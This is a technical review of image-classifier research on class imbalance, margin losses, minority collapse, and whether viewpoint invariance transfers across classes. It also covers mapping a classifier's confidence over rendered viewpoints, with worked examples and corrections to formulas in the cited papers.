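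A correct offset also does not give the network more to learn from. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined logit adjustment with extra image augmentation on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had 100 times as many pictures as its smallest. Accuracy was 62.4% on the classes with the most pictures and 26.1% on those with the fewest. Adding equal sampling of every class during training raised accuracy on the smallest classes to 31.4%, but lowered it to 48.7% on the largest classes and from 47.2% to 45.0% overall. Much of the gap remains after correcting for p(y), probably because a network cannot estimate p(x | y) well from a handful of pictures.

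### Margins and minority collapse

The margin of a training picture is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A small positive margin means the classifier got the picture right but might get a slightly different one wrong. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses a theoretical bound on the error for class j that grows with 1/(γⱼ√nⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of training pictures in the class and γⱼ is the smallest margin among them. A class with few pictures therefore needs a larger margin to keep the bound low.

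With two classes, moving the boundary towards one increases the other's margin by the same amount, so γ₁ + γ₂ is fixed. The problem is then to minimise

1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂)

At the minimum, moving the boundary slightly has no effect on the total, which requires γ₁²√n₁ = γ₂²√n₂. Each class's margin should therefore be proportional to n^(−1/4). If one class has 100 times as many pictures as the other, the rare class's margin should be about 3.2 times as large. Cao and colleagues apply the same rule to many classes by subtracting C/n_y^(1/4) from the correct class's score during training, where C is a constant chosen by experiment. Because the subtracted amount is larger for rare classes, the network has to score them further above the other classes to get a low loss.

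On CIFAR-10 with a 100:1 imbalance, the new loss reduced the error on a balanced test set from 29.6% to 26.7%. Also giving rare classes more weight late in training reduced it to 23.0%. On iNaturalist 2018, with 437,513 training pictures in 8,142 classes, the two changes together reduced the error from 42.9% to 32.0%. Cao and colleagues found that weighting or resampling from the start of training produced worse features than ordinary training.

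Menon and colleagues object that this loss would not minimise the balanced error even with unlimited data, because its margin depends only on the frequency of the correct class, not that of the competing class. Their loss sets the margin between the correct class y and a competitor y′ to ln(π_y′/π_y), where π is class frequency. But their objection concerns unlimited data, while Cao and colleagues' argument is about classes with very little data, which include most classes in a long tail.

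When class sizes are very unequal, rare classes can also become indistinguishable from one another. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified network in which training could set the last layer's features and class weights freely, within limits on their size. Each class's score is the product of its weight vector and the picture's features. With equal class sizes, the weight vectors spread out as far from each other as possible. When Fang and colleagues made one group of classes much larger than another, the vectors of the small classes moved closer together, and in the limit they became identical. They called this minority collapse and also saw it in experiments with real networks.

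If "mattress" and "hammock" have the same weight vector, it gives them the same score for every picture. Logit adjustment can raise both scores relative to "laptop", but it cannot separate the two classes if they have the same number of training examples, because they then receive equal offsets. Fang and colleagues found that showing the rare classes more often during training could counteract the collapse.

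### How error falls as a group grows

To predict how much additional pictures would help, one needs the relation between error and count. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for any group g within a dataset:

error_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The first term is the part of the error that falls only with more examples from the group, and the second is the part that falls with more examples from any group. The exponents p and q set how fast each part falls, while σ_g and τ_g set how large each part is. The last term, δ_g, remains however large the dataset becomes.

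If the group is kettles seen from behind, the first term covers what the network can learn only from rear views of kettles, such as how the spout disappears behind the body. The second covers what it can learn from other pictures, such as how metal reflects light. Pictures in which the kettle is indistinguishable from another object would contribute to δ_g.

The relative size of the terms varies with the task. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues trained networks to decide whether the subject of a picture moved by air or land, using birds, horses, planes and cars, and treated animals and vehicles as two groups. The fitted τ_g was almost zero for both, so pictures of vehicles did little to improve accuracy on animals. For animals, σ_g was 1.9, p was 0.47 and δ_g was 0.001, which gives an error of about 20% with 500 animal pictures and 7% with 5,000. In skin photographs grouped by the patient's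 age, examples from the other group seemed to improve accuracy for patients under 55 but not for older patients.

These fitted values are imprecise. The estimate of τ_g for animals was close to zero, but its standard deviation was about 1.8 million, so the data barely constrained it. Rolf and colleagues warn that a range of parameters can fit the same results. The formula also applies only above some minimum group size. At n_g = 0 the first term is infinite, so the formula gives no useful estimate for an empty cell.

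Even so, it can help decide how to divide a fixed number of training pictures among groups. If the groups differ only in how common they are, average error is lowest when each group's share of training is proportional to γ_g^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of the pictures in use. With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of use should make up about 19% of training. A rare group benefits more from each extra picture because it is on a steeper part of its curve. Rolf and colleagues also tested methods that give small groups more weight without new data. These methods helped most when a group was very small, but improving the mix of training examples helped more.

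Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested whether more examples from a group always help. They fine-tuned networks on sets of constant size, varying a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Some groups gained nothing. For example, a chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data included none of them or only them. But in a collection of skin photographs from several sources, accuracy on one source was almost 10% lower if the fine-tuning data had none of its pictures. Neither a group's share of the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted which groups would gain.

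The distance between groups in the network's internal features, measured only among examples with the same label, was the better predictor. When a network has similar features for two groups, examples of one can substitute for examples of the other. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits coloured red or green, which a network had to label odd or even. The features barely distinguished red from green, and accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many of them the fine-tuning set contained. The features did separate digits below 5 from higher ones, and accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share of the set approached zero.

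They also proved a version of this for networks with fixed features. Suppose the features of two groups with the same label differ by at most ε in total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Then changing the mix of groups in fine-tuning can alter the accuracy on either group by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

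Alloula and colleagues also compared front and side views in chest X-rays. The network's features differed more between views than between sexes or ethnic groups. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by view or imaging procedure raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or ethnicity had little effect. This supports measuring coverage by viewpoint, at least where the network's features differ greatly between views. However, all the tasks had only two labels, and they fitted straight lines to the results because power-law curves like those of Rolf and colleagues were too unstable to use.

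### Concept frequency in web-trained models

CLIP's web training data may include many pictures of a class, even though researchers call its way of classifying pictures by class name zero-shot classification. Udandarao and colleagues compared how often 4,029 concepts appeared in training data with the accuracy of 34 models. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so going from 1,000 pictures of a concept to 10,000 went with about the same gain as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

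The trend persisted when they controlled for how similar the training and test pictures were. They also built a test set from the 290 rare concepts described earlier, and models did much worse on it than on ImageNet. Part of this gap may exist because the rare concepts are harder to recognize, since people also struggle to tell a wormsnake from other small brown snakes. The straight line must flatten eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

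Wen and colleagues found that CLIP is nevertheless less sensitive to class imbalance than ordinary supervised classifiers. Its accuracy on an ImageNet class depended less on how often that class appeared in the training data, and the dependence weakened as the dataset grew. To find out why, they trained both kinds of model on matching data and varied one feature of the training at a time.

Wen and colleagues' main explanation is that CLIP is trained on a different classification problem at every step. An ordinary classifier compares each picture with the full list of classes, so the common classes always compete with the rare ones. CLIP compares a picture only with the captions in the current batch, a small random sample of the dataset that leaves out most classes. Wen and colleagues reproduced some of the benefit in a supervised classifier by using only a random subset of the classes at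 each step. More descriptive captions, more data and a wider range of concepts also helped.

The mathematics of CLIP's loss supports the same conclusion, because a caption that is common in the dataset also appears often as a wrong answer for other pictures. With unlimited data, the best score for a picture x and a caption t is therefore, up to a constant, the logarithm of p(t | x)/p(t). This ratio equals p(x | t)/p(x), so the caption's frequency cancels, much as p(y) does in logit adjustment.

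For the laptops and mattresses, this would remove the factor of 5 that comes from class size but not the factor of 20. Captions rarely mention the viewpoint, so p(x | t) still reflects how often people photograph each object from the front. A CLIP-based model could therefore handle rare classes fairly well and still mistake a mattress for a computer.

The same distinction may reconcile the two sets of findings. CLIP's loss can cancel a common name's advantage over a rare one, but the model still has to learn what each thing looks like from the available pictures. Udandarao and colleagues' trend may largely reflect the difficulty of learning this from few pictures, which adjusting the scores cannot solve.

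## Whether viewpoint tolerance carries over from one class to another

Suppose a training set shows cups from all sides but kettles only from the front. Only the cup images show how an object's appearance changes as the camera circles it. If a network could apply that information to kettles, the missing kettle views would matter much less. In the formula of Rolf and colleagues, this benefit would appear in the term that shrinks as the training set gains examples from any group.

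The training loss does not determine whether viewpoint tolerance carries over from one class to another. Suppose the training set has no pictures of kettles from behind. The count n(y, v) is then zero for that class and viewpoint, so the product for "kettle" in Bayes' rule is zero for such a picture. If no cup or bowl could produce the picture either, the other products are also zero. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, and any output is compatible with the lowest possible loss. The actual output depends on the network's architecture and on how training fits the existing pictures, so researchers have to find it by experiment.

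### Invariance and class size

*Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* examines the question with changes that apply to every class in the same way, such as rotating a picture or altering its background. Its measure of invariance compares a network's probabilities p for a picture with its probabilities q for a changed version, using the KL divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The expected KL divergence, or eKLD, is the average of D over many pictures and many random changes. It is zero if no change affects the output, and it has no upper limit. If turning a cup changes the probabilities for cup, bowl and hat from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, D is 0.26. The top class is still "cup", so a loss of invariance does not always produce an error. Averaging over the pictures of one class gives an eKLD for that class.

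The experiments used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of small pictures of 49 handwritten characters from classical Japanese texts. The researchers made three versions of it. In one they rotated each picture by a random angle, in another they replaced the black background with a random dark grey, and in the third they thickened or thinned the strokes. Each picture received a single random change that stayed the same throughout training, so a class with five pictures had only five rotations.

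They then removed pictures until the classes formed a steep long tail. Each training set had 7,864 pictures, with 4,828 in the largest class. Class size fell with the square of a class's rank, so the second class had about 1,200 pictures and more than a third of the classes had the minimum of five. Some characters are easier to recognise than others, so the researchers drew 30 random orderings of the classes from largest to smallest and trained separate networks on each, which meant a character that was common in one training set could be rare in another.

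In all three versions, eKLD on new test pictures was higher for smaller classes. Rotating a picture changed the output little if the character came from a large class and much more if it came from a small one, although rotation works the same way for every character. This pattern held for two different convolutional architectures.

Resampling to correct for unequal class frequency partly helped. When the later part of training drew every class equally often, eKLD was generally lower at a given class size, but small classes still had much higher values than large ones. Equal sampling repeats the same five pictures more often and adds no new rotations.

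A small class in these sets has few handwritten originals as well as few rotations. To separate these two factors, the researchers built further training sets in which every class had five originals, but larger classes had more transformed copies of them. Invariance still rose with class size, so the variety of transformations seems to matter even when the number of originals is fixed. However, the larger classes still had more pictures in total, so how often a class appeared in training may explain part of the trend.

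### Generating the missing variation

If a classifier does not transfer an invariance from large classes to small ones, a second model might. Generative invariance transfer (GIT) first trains an image-to-image model on the same unbalanced dataset. This model uses a picture and a random code to produce a variation of the picture. It does not receive the class label, which encourages it to learn changes that suit any class. While the classifier trains, GIT replaces every small-class picture in half of each batch with a generated variation under the same label. The size limit for a "small" class ranged from 20 to 500 pictures, depending on the dataset. Without a limit, flaws in the generated pictures reduced accuracy on large classes.

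GIT made eKLD more even across class sizes and usually raised balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally. On the characters with thickened or thinned strokes, balanced accuracy was 39.5% with resampling alone, 49.2% with resampling and GIT, and 53.6% with unlimited use of the true transformation. On a long-tailed set of German traffic signs, it was 68.9% with ordinary training, 64.5% with resampling, and 75.2% with resampling and GIT. Gains were smaller on other datasets. On a long-tailed CIFAR-100, adding GIT to resampling and the margin loss of Cao and colleagues raised accuracy from 43.2% to 44.4%. GIT brought no improvement on iNaturalist, possibly because the model could not alter pictures of thousands of species without making the species harder to tell apart.

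Greater invariance probably explains only part of these gains. On the characters with grey backgrounds, GIT reached 50.0%, while applying the true background change without limit reached 44.2%. The researchers suggest that the generated pictures also included natural variation in handwriting. On CIFAR-100 with an ordinary loss, a standard set of hand-designed alterations reached 45.5%, compared with 42.7% for GIT.

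The researchers did not try GIT on rotation because they knew of no successful attempt to train a model of this kind to rotate pictures. A change of azimuth would be even harder, because the model would have to generate the side of the kettle that is not visible in the photograph.

### A digit without its upright pose

The small Kuzushiji classes were short of both images and rotations. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested a class that had many images but was missing one pose.

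One experiment rotated every image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to N equally spaced angles. With N = 8, each digit appears at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. The training set included all eight poses for nine of the ten digit classes but omitted the upright images of the tenth, for example 5. Rotating a flat image changes pose rather than viewpoint, but the experiment still tests whether tolerance carries over from one class to another. The other nine classes contain all the evidence a network would need to learn that an upright digit and a tilted one are the same digit.

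Perin and Deny trained three kinds of network. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image. A Vision Transformer (ViT) divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. The researchers repeated the test with each digit in turn as the incomplete class.

All three networks did about as well on new pictures of familiar combinations of digit and angle as on the training pictures, but considerably worse on the missing upright digits. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually with N, because a larger N brought the nearest remaining poses closer to upright, and with enough angles the networks succeeded.

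With eight angles, the nearest training pictures of the incomplete class are 45° away from the test picture, and a picture from another class may look more like it than they do. Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 might look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

### The kernel argument

Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of infinitely wide networks, in which the number of units in each layer grows without limit. In this limit, if the initial weights are suitably scaled, training on squared error becomes equivalent to kernel regression. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two pictures are. Here the architecture determines the kernel, and training does not change it. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new picture as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pictures, with weights that reproduce the training labels.

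The dataset consists of one picture of class A and one of class B, each rotated to N angles. The A pictures have the label +1 and the B pictures have the label −1. All 2N pictures are arranged in a circle in the order A₀, B₀, A₁, B₁ and so on, where the subscript counts the steps of rotation. The Gram matrix K contains the similarity of every pair of pictures.

Turning two pictures by the same angle leaves their similarity unchanged. If neighbours in the circle are also equally similar all the way round, each entry of K depends only on how many places apart the two pictures are, and the similarity of pictures j places apart can be written cⱼ. Each row of K is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes K a circulant matrix. For two real digits, K is only approximately circulant, so Perin and Deny average the entries along each diagonal.

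The Fourier transform turns any list of numbers around the circle into a sum of waves. Multiplying a wave with m cycles by a circulant matrix only rescales it, by the factor

λₘ = Σⱼ cⱼ cos(πjm/N)

The true labels +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on form the fastest possible wave, with N cycles. Its factor is

λ_N = c₀ − c₁ + c₂ − c₃ + …

The terms with a plus sign are similarities within a class, and those with a minus sign are similarities between the classes. λ_N is therefore large when the classes are well separated.

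Now suppose that the label of A₀ is missing. Kernel regression fills it in with the value that makes yᵀK⁻¹y smallest, where y is the list of all 2N labels. Call that value 1 − ε, so that ε is the error. The list y is then the fast wave minus a spike of height ε at A₀. Because K⁻¹ divides the fast wave by λ_N, and a spike contains every wave in equal amounts, the part of yᵀK⁻¹y that depends on ε is

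ε² · average(1/λₘ) − 2ε/λ_N

where the average runs over all 2N waves. This is smallest at

ε = (1/λ_N) / average(1/λₘ)

The prediction has the correct sign if ε is less than 1.

The case N = 2, where each digit appears upright and upside down, is small enough to check by hand. Let a be the similarity between a digit and its own upside-down copy, and b the similarity between pictures of different digits. The similarities around the circle are 1, b, a, b, and the four factors are 1 + a + 2b, 1 − a, 1 + a − 2b and 1 − a. The third factor is λ_N.

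If a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, each picture looks more like the other digit than like its own upside-down copy. The factors are 2.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. Their inverses are 0.5, 1.25, 2.5 and 1.25, with an average of 1.375, so ε = 2.5/1.375 = 1.82. The prediction for the missing picture is −0.82, which puts it firmly in the wrong class. Changing either similarity can correct the answer:

| Case | a | b | 1/λ_N | Average of 1/λ | ε | Prediction |
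|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.50 | 1.38 | 1.82 | −0.82 |
| Digits less alike | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Upside-down copy more alike | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.91 | 5.32 | 0.17 | +0.83 |

Making the digits less alike lowers the numerator of ε. Making a digit more like its own rotated copy raises the denominator, because the factor 1 − a shrinks to 0.1 and its inverse grows to 10. The digit 0 has a high value of a because of its shape. For other digits, the usual way to make neighbouring rotations more alike is to add more angles.

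Perin and Deny illustrate the effect of more angles with points on two parallel circles, one for each class, and a similarity that decreases with distance d. With circles of radius 1 placed 0.71 apart and a similarity of exp(−d²), their formula gives a prediction of −0.38 (the wrong class) for four angles and +0.70 (the right class) for eight. The only difference between the two cases is that the rotations are more closely spaced in the second.

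Nothing in the formula transfers knowledge of rotation from class B to class A. Class B has all its poses, but in the small example its pictures only move the prediction towards −1, and they move it further the more they resemble the missing picture.

An architecture can remove the problem if it builds in the right invariance. When a network responds identically to a picture and its transformed copy, a equals 1, so 1 − a is zero and ε falls to zero. A CNN that averages its final features over the whole picture, a step called global average pooling, does this for sideways shifts. Averaging does not guarantee the same for rotations. The network with this step still had small errors on rotated digits, but the formula matched those errors less closely.

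For MLPs and for CNNs without the averaging step, the formula's predictions closely matched the errors of exact kernel regression on pairs of digits, and roughly matched those of an MLP of ordinary width. With 13 originals per class, the formula still predicted which pairs would be harder, but it no longer predicted the size of the errors correctly. When Perin and Deny extended it to all ten digits, its predicted accuracy rose with N about as gradually as a trained MLP's accuracy did.

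Assuming infinite width is a strong assumption, because in ordinary networks the learned features change during training, and so do the similarities between pictures. If training on nine complete digits made rotated copies of every digit more alike, *a* would rise for the incomplete class too, and the invariance would carry over. Perin and Deny saw no sign of this on rotated digits, but they do not rule it out for other datasets, deeper networks or other ways of setting the initial weights. Their proof also assumes that rotation acts directly on the pixels. A camera moving around a kettle reveals parts that were hidden before, so the formula does not apply directly to changes of viewpoint. Perin and Deny expect ordinary networks to do no better with such changes.

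### Filling more cells with the same number of pictures

Madan and colleagues obtained more encouraging results, mostly with three-dimensional objects. They tested only on the held-out cells described earlier, one per row and column of a coverage table, and varied the number of other cells used for training. Every class had the same number of training cells, as did every viewpoint, and the total number of training pictures stayed fixed.

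Biased-Cars, one of the study's datasets, consists of computer-generated street scenes with five car models and five azimuth ranges, from the front of the car to its side. The training set had 3,400 pictures, which gave 340 for each combination of model and azimuth range when training covered 10 combinations, and 170 when it covered all 20 available. The study used the same design for photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, with six classes and six azimuths, and for handwritten digits at nine positions or nine sizes. Every network started from random weights, so earlier training on other photographs could not have supplied the missing views.

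In all four datasets, spreading the training pictures over more combinations of class and viewpoint raised accuracy on combinations held out of training. Accuracy on new pictures of the training combinations fell somewhat, because each class and viewpoint covered a wider variety of pictures. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set would therefore have favoured the narrower training set, even though training on it gave lower accuracy on unfamiliar combinations.

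The networks classified both the object and its viewpoint, and the reported accuracy is the geometric mean of the two scores. The combined score rose consistently, but the separate scores did not always. The evidence for class recognition alone is therefore somewhat weaker than the main result suggests.

As the number of training cells grows, a held-out cell is also more likely to have training pictures at neighbouring angles. To check whether this explained the improvement, Madan and colleagues started with the cells closest in angle to the held-out ones and added cells at increasing distances. Accuracy on the held-out cells still rose, so proximity to a familiar view explains at most part of the improvement. This is evidence against applying the kernel argument to these networks unchanged.

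In another test, networks trained on cars seen from front to side were tested on views from side to back, which were not in the training data for any class. The networks again recognized the car model better as the number of training cells grew.

Much of ResNet-18's success with digits at different positions comes from built-in invariance, because the network averages its features over the picture before the final layers. When Madan and colleagues removed that step, recognition of digits at held-out positions dropped to the baseline, which agrees with Perin and Deny's result for shifts. ResNet-18 has no corresponding step for azimuth, so its gains on cars and toy vehicles must have come from training.

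### Separate tasks and specialised units

Madan and colleagues compared two ways of predicting class and viewpoint. The shared design used the same convolutional layers for both tasks but gave each task its own final layers. The separate design used one network per task. Across five convolutional architectures, the shared design did equally well or slightly better on the training cells, but the separate design did far better on held-out cells.

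At the same width, the separate design has twice as many units as the shared one, so the researchers also varied the width. Separate networks at a quarter of the usual width still beat a shared network at four times the usual width, even though the shared network had eight times as many units in total. An ordinary image classifier predicts only the class, so it is more like one of the two separate networks. The poor results of the shared networks may therefore be weak evidence about ordinary classifiers.

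To look for a cause, Madan and colleagues gave each unit in the last convolutional layer a selectivity score as well as the invariance score described earlier. Both use the same scaled average responses. A unit's preferred class is the one with the highest average response over all viewpoints. If â is that average and ā is the average over the other classes, the unit's selectivity for class is

S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

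They combined this with the invariance score I in a specialisation score, √(S · I).

Suppose one unit responds to a car model with 0.9, 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 at the five viewpoints, and averages 0.1 for the other models. Its selectivity is 0.8. Its responses to that model differ by at most 0.2, so its invariance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and its specialisation is also 0.8. A second unit responds to the same model with 1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and also averages 0.1 for the others. Its selectivity is still 0.67, but its invariance is only 0.1, which lowers its specialisation to 0.26. This unit would be little use for recognising the car at the last two viewpoints.

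The median specialisation score rose with the number of training cells and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. Invariance accounted for more of these differences than selectivity did. A unit that distinguishes viewpoints cannot also be invariant to them, so a shared layer has to divide its units between the tasks. In the shared networks, about half of the units were more selective for class and half for viewpoint.

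These scores rose and fell with accuracy on the held-out cells, but this does not establish that specialised units caused the accuracy. Madan and colleagues also note that a network could recognise an object through a combination of units, none of which is invariant by itself. Altering the units and measuring the effect on accuracy would test causation more directly.

### Objects known from a few views

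Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023) varied the number of training views per object in *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. They generated 10,000 shapes of bent wire, which they call paperclips, and treated each shape as a class. Little of a thin wire is hidden from any angle, so most of the change between views comes from geometry. They trained networks on between 1 and 12 equally spaced views around one axis, then tested them on rotations around all three axes.

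With one or two training views, the networks recognised a shape only near those views, as a method that compares 2D images would. With three or more, they were more accurate between the training views than such a method would be. In a related test with training views at −15° and 15°, the networks handled views between the familiar ones better than views beyond them. Accuracy was higher at 0° than at 30°, although both are 15° from the nearest training view. Rotations around new axes remained difficult even with 12 training views.

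The most direct evidence on transfer between classes comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who varied the number of training shapes from 10 to 10,000. Networks trained on more shapes recognised those shapes better from new angles, even with the same number of views per shape. They conclude that networks partly learn features that are useful for any shape. If so, training on some objects changes how the network processes others, which the infinite-width theory rules out.

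This is still a limited kind of transfer, because all the shapes had training views at the same angles, so no shape supplied a view the others lacked. The total number of pictures also grew with the number of shapes, unlike in Madan and colleagues' design, so part of the improvement may come from more data. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained consistent results with untextured computer models of chairs and with several architectures, including a Vision Transformer.

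### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Perin and Deny found that accuracy on a missing pose rises gradually with the number of angles, and they emphasise how poor it is with few angles. Madan and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out cells rises with the number of training cells, including in a further test with rotated digits, and they emphasise the improvement.

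The experiments also differed widely in how far test views were from the nearest training views. In the rotated-digit test with eight angles, the missing pose was 45° from the nearest training pose of its class. With 12 paperclip views, a new view around the training axis is never more than 15° from a familiar one. In Biased-Cars, each held-out range is 18° wide, so a view in that range is at most 9° from a training range if the ranges on both sides are in training. In the Kuzushiji sets, a new random rotation is on average 30° from the nearest of five random training angles, but only about 0.04° from the nearest of 4,828. A network could therefore appear invariant on the largest class without learning anything general about rotation.

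Small classes may have few original pictures as well as wide gaps, and the two problems have different effects. A large class total cannot make up for a wide gap, since the networks failed on the digit's missing pose even though that digit had thousands of pictures. In Biased-Cars, every car model had the same share of the 3,400 pictures, whether those pictures filled ten cells or twenty. Its results therefore concern how to spread a fixed number of pictures, and do not show that a class with five pictures would benefit from variety in other classes.

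The choice of measure also matters. If rotating a picture lowers confidence in the correct class from 0.95 to 0.60, eKLD rises but accuracy does not change. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* could therefore find poor invariance where Madan and colleagues would count a correct answer. A network that must also report the viewpoint has to preserve information that an ordinary classifier could discard, and in the shared networks this coincided with lower accuracy on unfamiliar combinations.

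The main remaining dispute is about feature learning. If similarities between pictures stay fixed, training on cups from every viewpoint does not help with kettles. The results with more paperclip shapes and with increasingly distant training cells suggest that similarities do change in practice, and that other classes contribute to the change. None of these experiments measured how many views of one class are worth one view of another. They also used fairly small networks and mostly artificial pictures, so they do not show how large pretrained models would respond to fine-tuning on more viewpoints.

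The kettle row in the earlier coverage table has a much wider gap than most of the successful tests. The training set has no kettles between 90° and 270°, so a kettle seen from directly behind is at least 90° from the nearest training picture. Only the side-to-back test with cars involved gaps of that size, and the rear half of a car shares many features with the front half, including wheels, windows and a similar outline. A kettle seen from behind doesn't show its spout, one of the parts that distinguish it from a jug or a pot. This evidence suggests that adding more rear views of cups would help much less than adding even a few rear views of kettles.

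## Mapping a classifier's confidence across viewpoints

The transfer experiments controlled which views went into training. Most people who use a classifier have only the finished network and no record of the viewpoints in its training photographs, but they can still show it an object from many directions and record how its confidence changes. In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Abdullah Hamdi and Bernard Ghanem do this with computer models of objects, then use the results to draw conclusions about the training data.

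They record the function

f(u) = C_z(R(S_z, u))

Here S_z is a 3D model of an object of class z, u is the viewpoint, R is a renderer (a program that draws the object as a camera at u would see it), and C_z is the softmax probability that the network gives class z. Only u varies. If the object is a cup, f(u) is the network's confidence in "cup" at viewpoint u, even if another class scores higher there. With 1,000 classes, a score of 0.3 can be the highest, so a low value of f does not always mean a wrong answer.

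For one teapot, a small change in azimuth reduced the confidence of InceptionV3, an accurate network at the time, from 100% to almost zero. Researchers in the laboratory recognised the same teapot from every angle.

### The cost of a complete map

A semantic map plots f against azimuth and elevation. Hamdi and Ghanem covered azimuths from 0° to 360° and elevations from −10° to 90° in steps of 3°, which takes about 120 × 34 = 4,080 pictures for each shape and network. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and 100 shapes, ten from each of ten classes (aeroplane, bathtub, bench, bottle, chair, cup, piano, rifle, vase and toilet). The total is about 1.6 million pictures.

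That is practical for two angles. But a grid with N steps for each of n parameters needs Nⁿ pictures, and a scene has many more than two parameters, including distance, in-plane rotation and the direction of the light. With 180 steps for each of eight parameters, the grid needs 180⁸, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸, pictures. A computer that processed a million pictures a second would take about 35,000 years.

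### Growing a region from one viewpoint

To avoid the grid, Hamdi and Ghanem start from a single viewpoint u₀ and expand a box around it. They define a robust region as a box that contains u₀, in which the average of f is at least 1 − ε_m and its variance is at most ε_v, for two small thresholds. An adversarial region is the same thing for 1 − f, so the score there is consistently low. (Their printed definition asks for high variance in an adversarial region. This must be a slip, because f and 1 − f have the same variance.)

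With one angle, the box is an interval from a to b. Maximising the area under f between a and b would not work as a way to find it, because f is never negative and a wider interval never has less area. The first method, which they call naive, therefore subtracts the area from a penalty on width and minimises the result:

L = −∫ₐᵇ f(u) du + (λ/2)(b − a)²

The slopes of this loss are

∂L/∂a = f(a) − λ(b − a)

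∂L/∂b = −f(b) + λ(b − a)

At each step, the program moves a and b against these slopes. The distance is the slope times a learning rate η. Both η and the penalty λ were 0.1.

Suppose f = 1 over a wide plateau and the program starts with an interval 1° wide in the middle of it. At each step, each edge moves outwards by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1w), where w is the current width, so the width changes from w to 0.98w + 0.2. It is 1.18° after one step, 8.8° after 100 and 10.0° after 800, the number of steps they used. It stops growing there because the slope is zero when w = 1/λ = 10°. The result is the same whether the plateau is 40° or 200° wide. A plateau at 0.5 would give a width of 5°, so on any wide plateau this method measures the height of the score, not the plateau's width.

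The same arithmetic explains a difference that Hamdi and Ghanem noticed between their methods. Starting from 120° and 140°, the naive method found two different intervals within one robust region. On a flat plateau, every interval 10° wide has a loss of −10 + 5 = −5, so nothing in the loss moves the interval towards the plateau's edges.

The paper's main text omits the minus sign before the integral in one expression for L, and minimising that version would shrink the interval to nothing. The slopes printed beside it are correct. The formula for many dimensions reverses the signs of both penalty terms, which would push the edges outwards faster as the box grew. The two-dimensional formulas in the appendix have the right signs.

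The other two methods compare the interval with a thin border around it. The border on each side is α/2 times the interval's width, with α = 0.05, so a 40° interval has a border of 1° on either side. The aim is a low score in the border and a high score inside. The black-box version needs only the network's output. It minimises the border's area minus the interval's area, which gives an edge slope of

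∂L/∂b = (1 + α/2) f(B) + (α/2) f(A) − 2f(b)

where A and B are the outer limits of the border. On a plateau at 1 this is 1 + α − 2 = −0.95, so the edge keeps moving outwards at a steady rate, whatever the width. If the score falls away from the centre in the same way on both sides, f(A) and f(B) are no larger than f(b), and the slope stays negative until the score is close to zero. The edge does not stop at the first sharp drop.

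The white-box version also uses the slope of f itself, which requires access to the network's internals and a renderer that can pass gradients back to the viewpoint. As the border becomes infinitely thin, the slope of the loss at the right-hand edge is

∂L/∂b = (β/2) · [(b − a) f′(b) + f(a)] − (1 − β/2) f(b)

and at the left-hand edge it is

∂L/∂a = (β/2) · [(b − a) f′(a) − f(b)] + (1 − β/2) f(a)

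The paper prints + f(b) in the second formula, but the line before it implies − f(b). The constant β, which was 0.0009 in the experiments, sets how much the slope of f matters. Even if the score fell by 1.0 within one degree at the edge of a 60° interval, the gradient term would be only 0.027, compared with up to 1 from the score. With that setting, the white-box method is close to growth without any penalty, and it also stops mainly where the score approaches zero.

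A simple profile shows what the three methods measure. Let f be 1 over 40°, 0.3 for another 10° on each side, and zero beyond that. Starting from the centre, the printed one-angle formulas give these results within 800 steps:

| Method | Final width | Average score inside |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10° | 1.00 |
| Black-box | 60° | 0.77 |
| White-box | 60° | 0.77 |

None of the algorithms finds the 40° range over which the network is confident. The wider intervals would also fail the definition of a robust region unless the thresholds were loose, and the algorithms never check the thresholds.

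With two angles, the naive method behaves differently because the gain from moving an edge now grows with the edge's length. The penalty grows at the same rate, so for a square with side s on a plateau at 1, the slope at each edge has magnitude s(1 − λ), and the gain exceeds the penalty as long as λ is below 1. An edge stops moving only when the average score at its two corners falls to λ, or 0.1. Hamdi and Ghanem still report smaller regions from the naive method with two angles, but the limit of 1/λ cannot be the reason.

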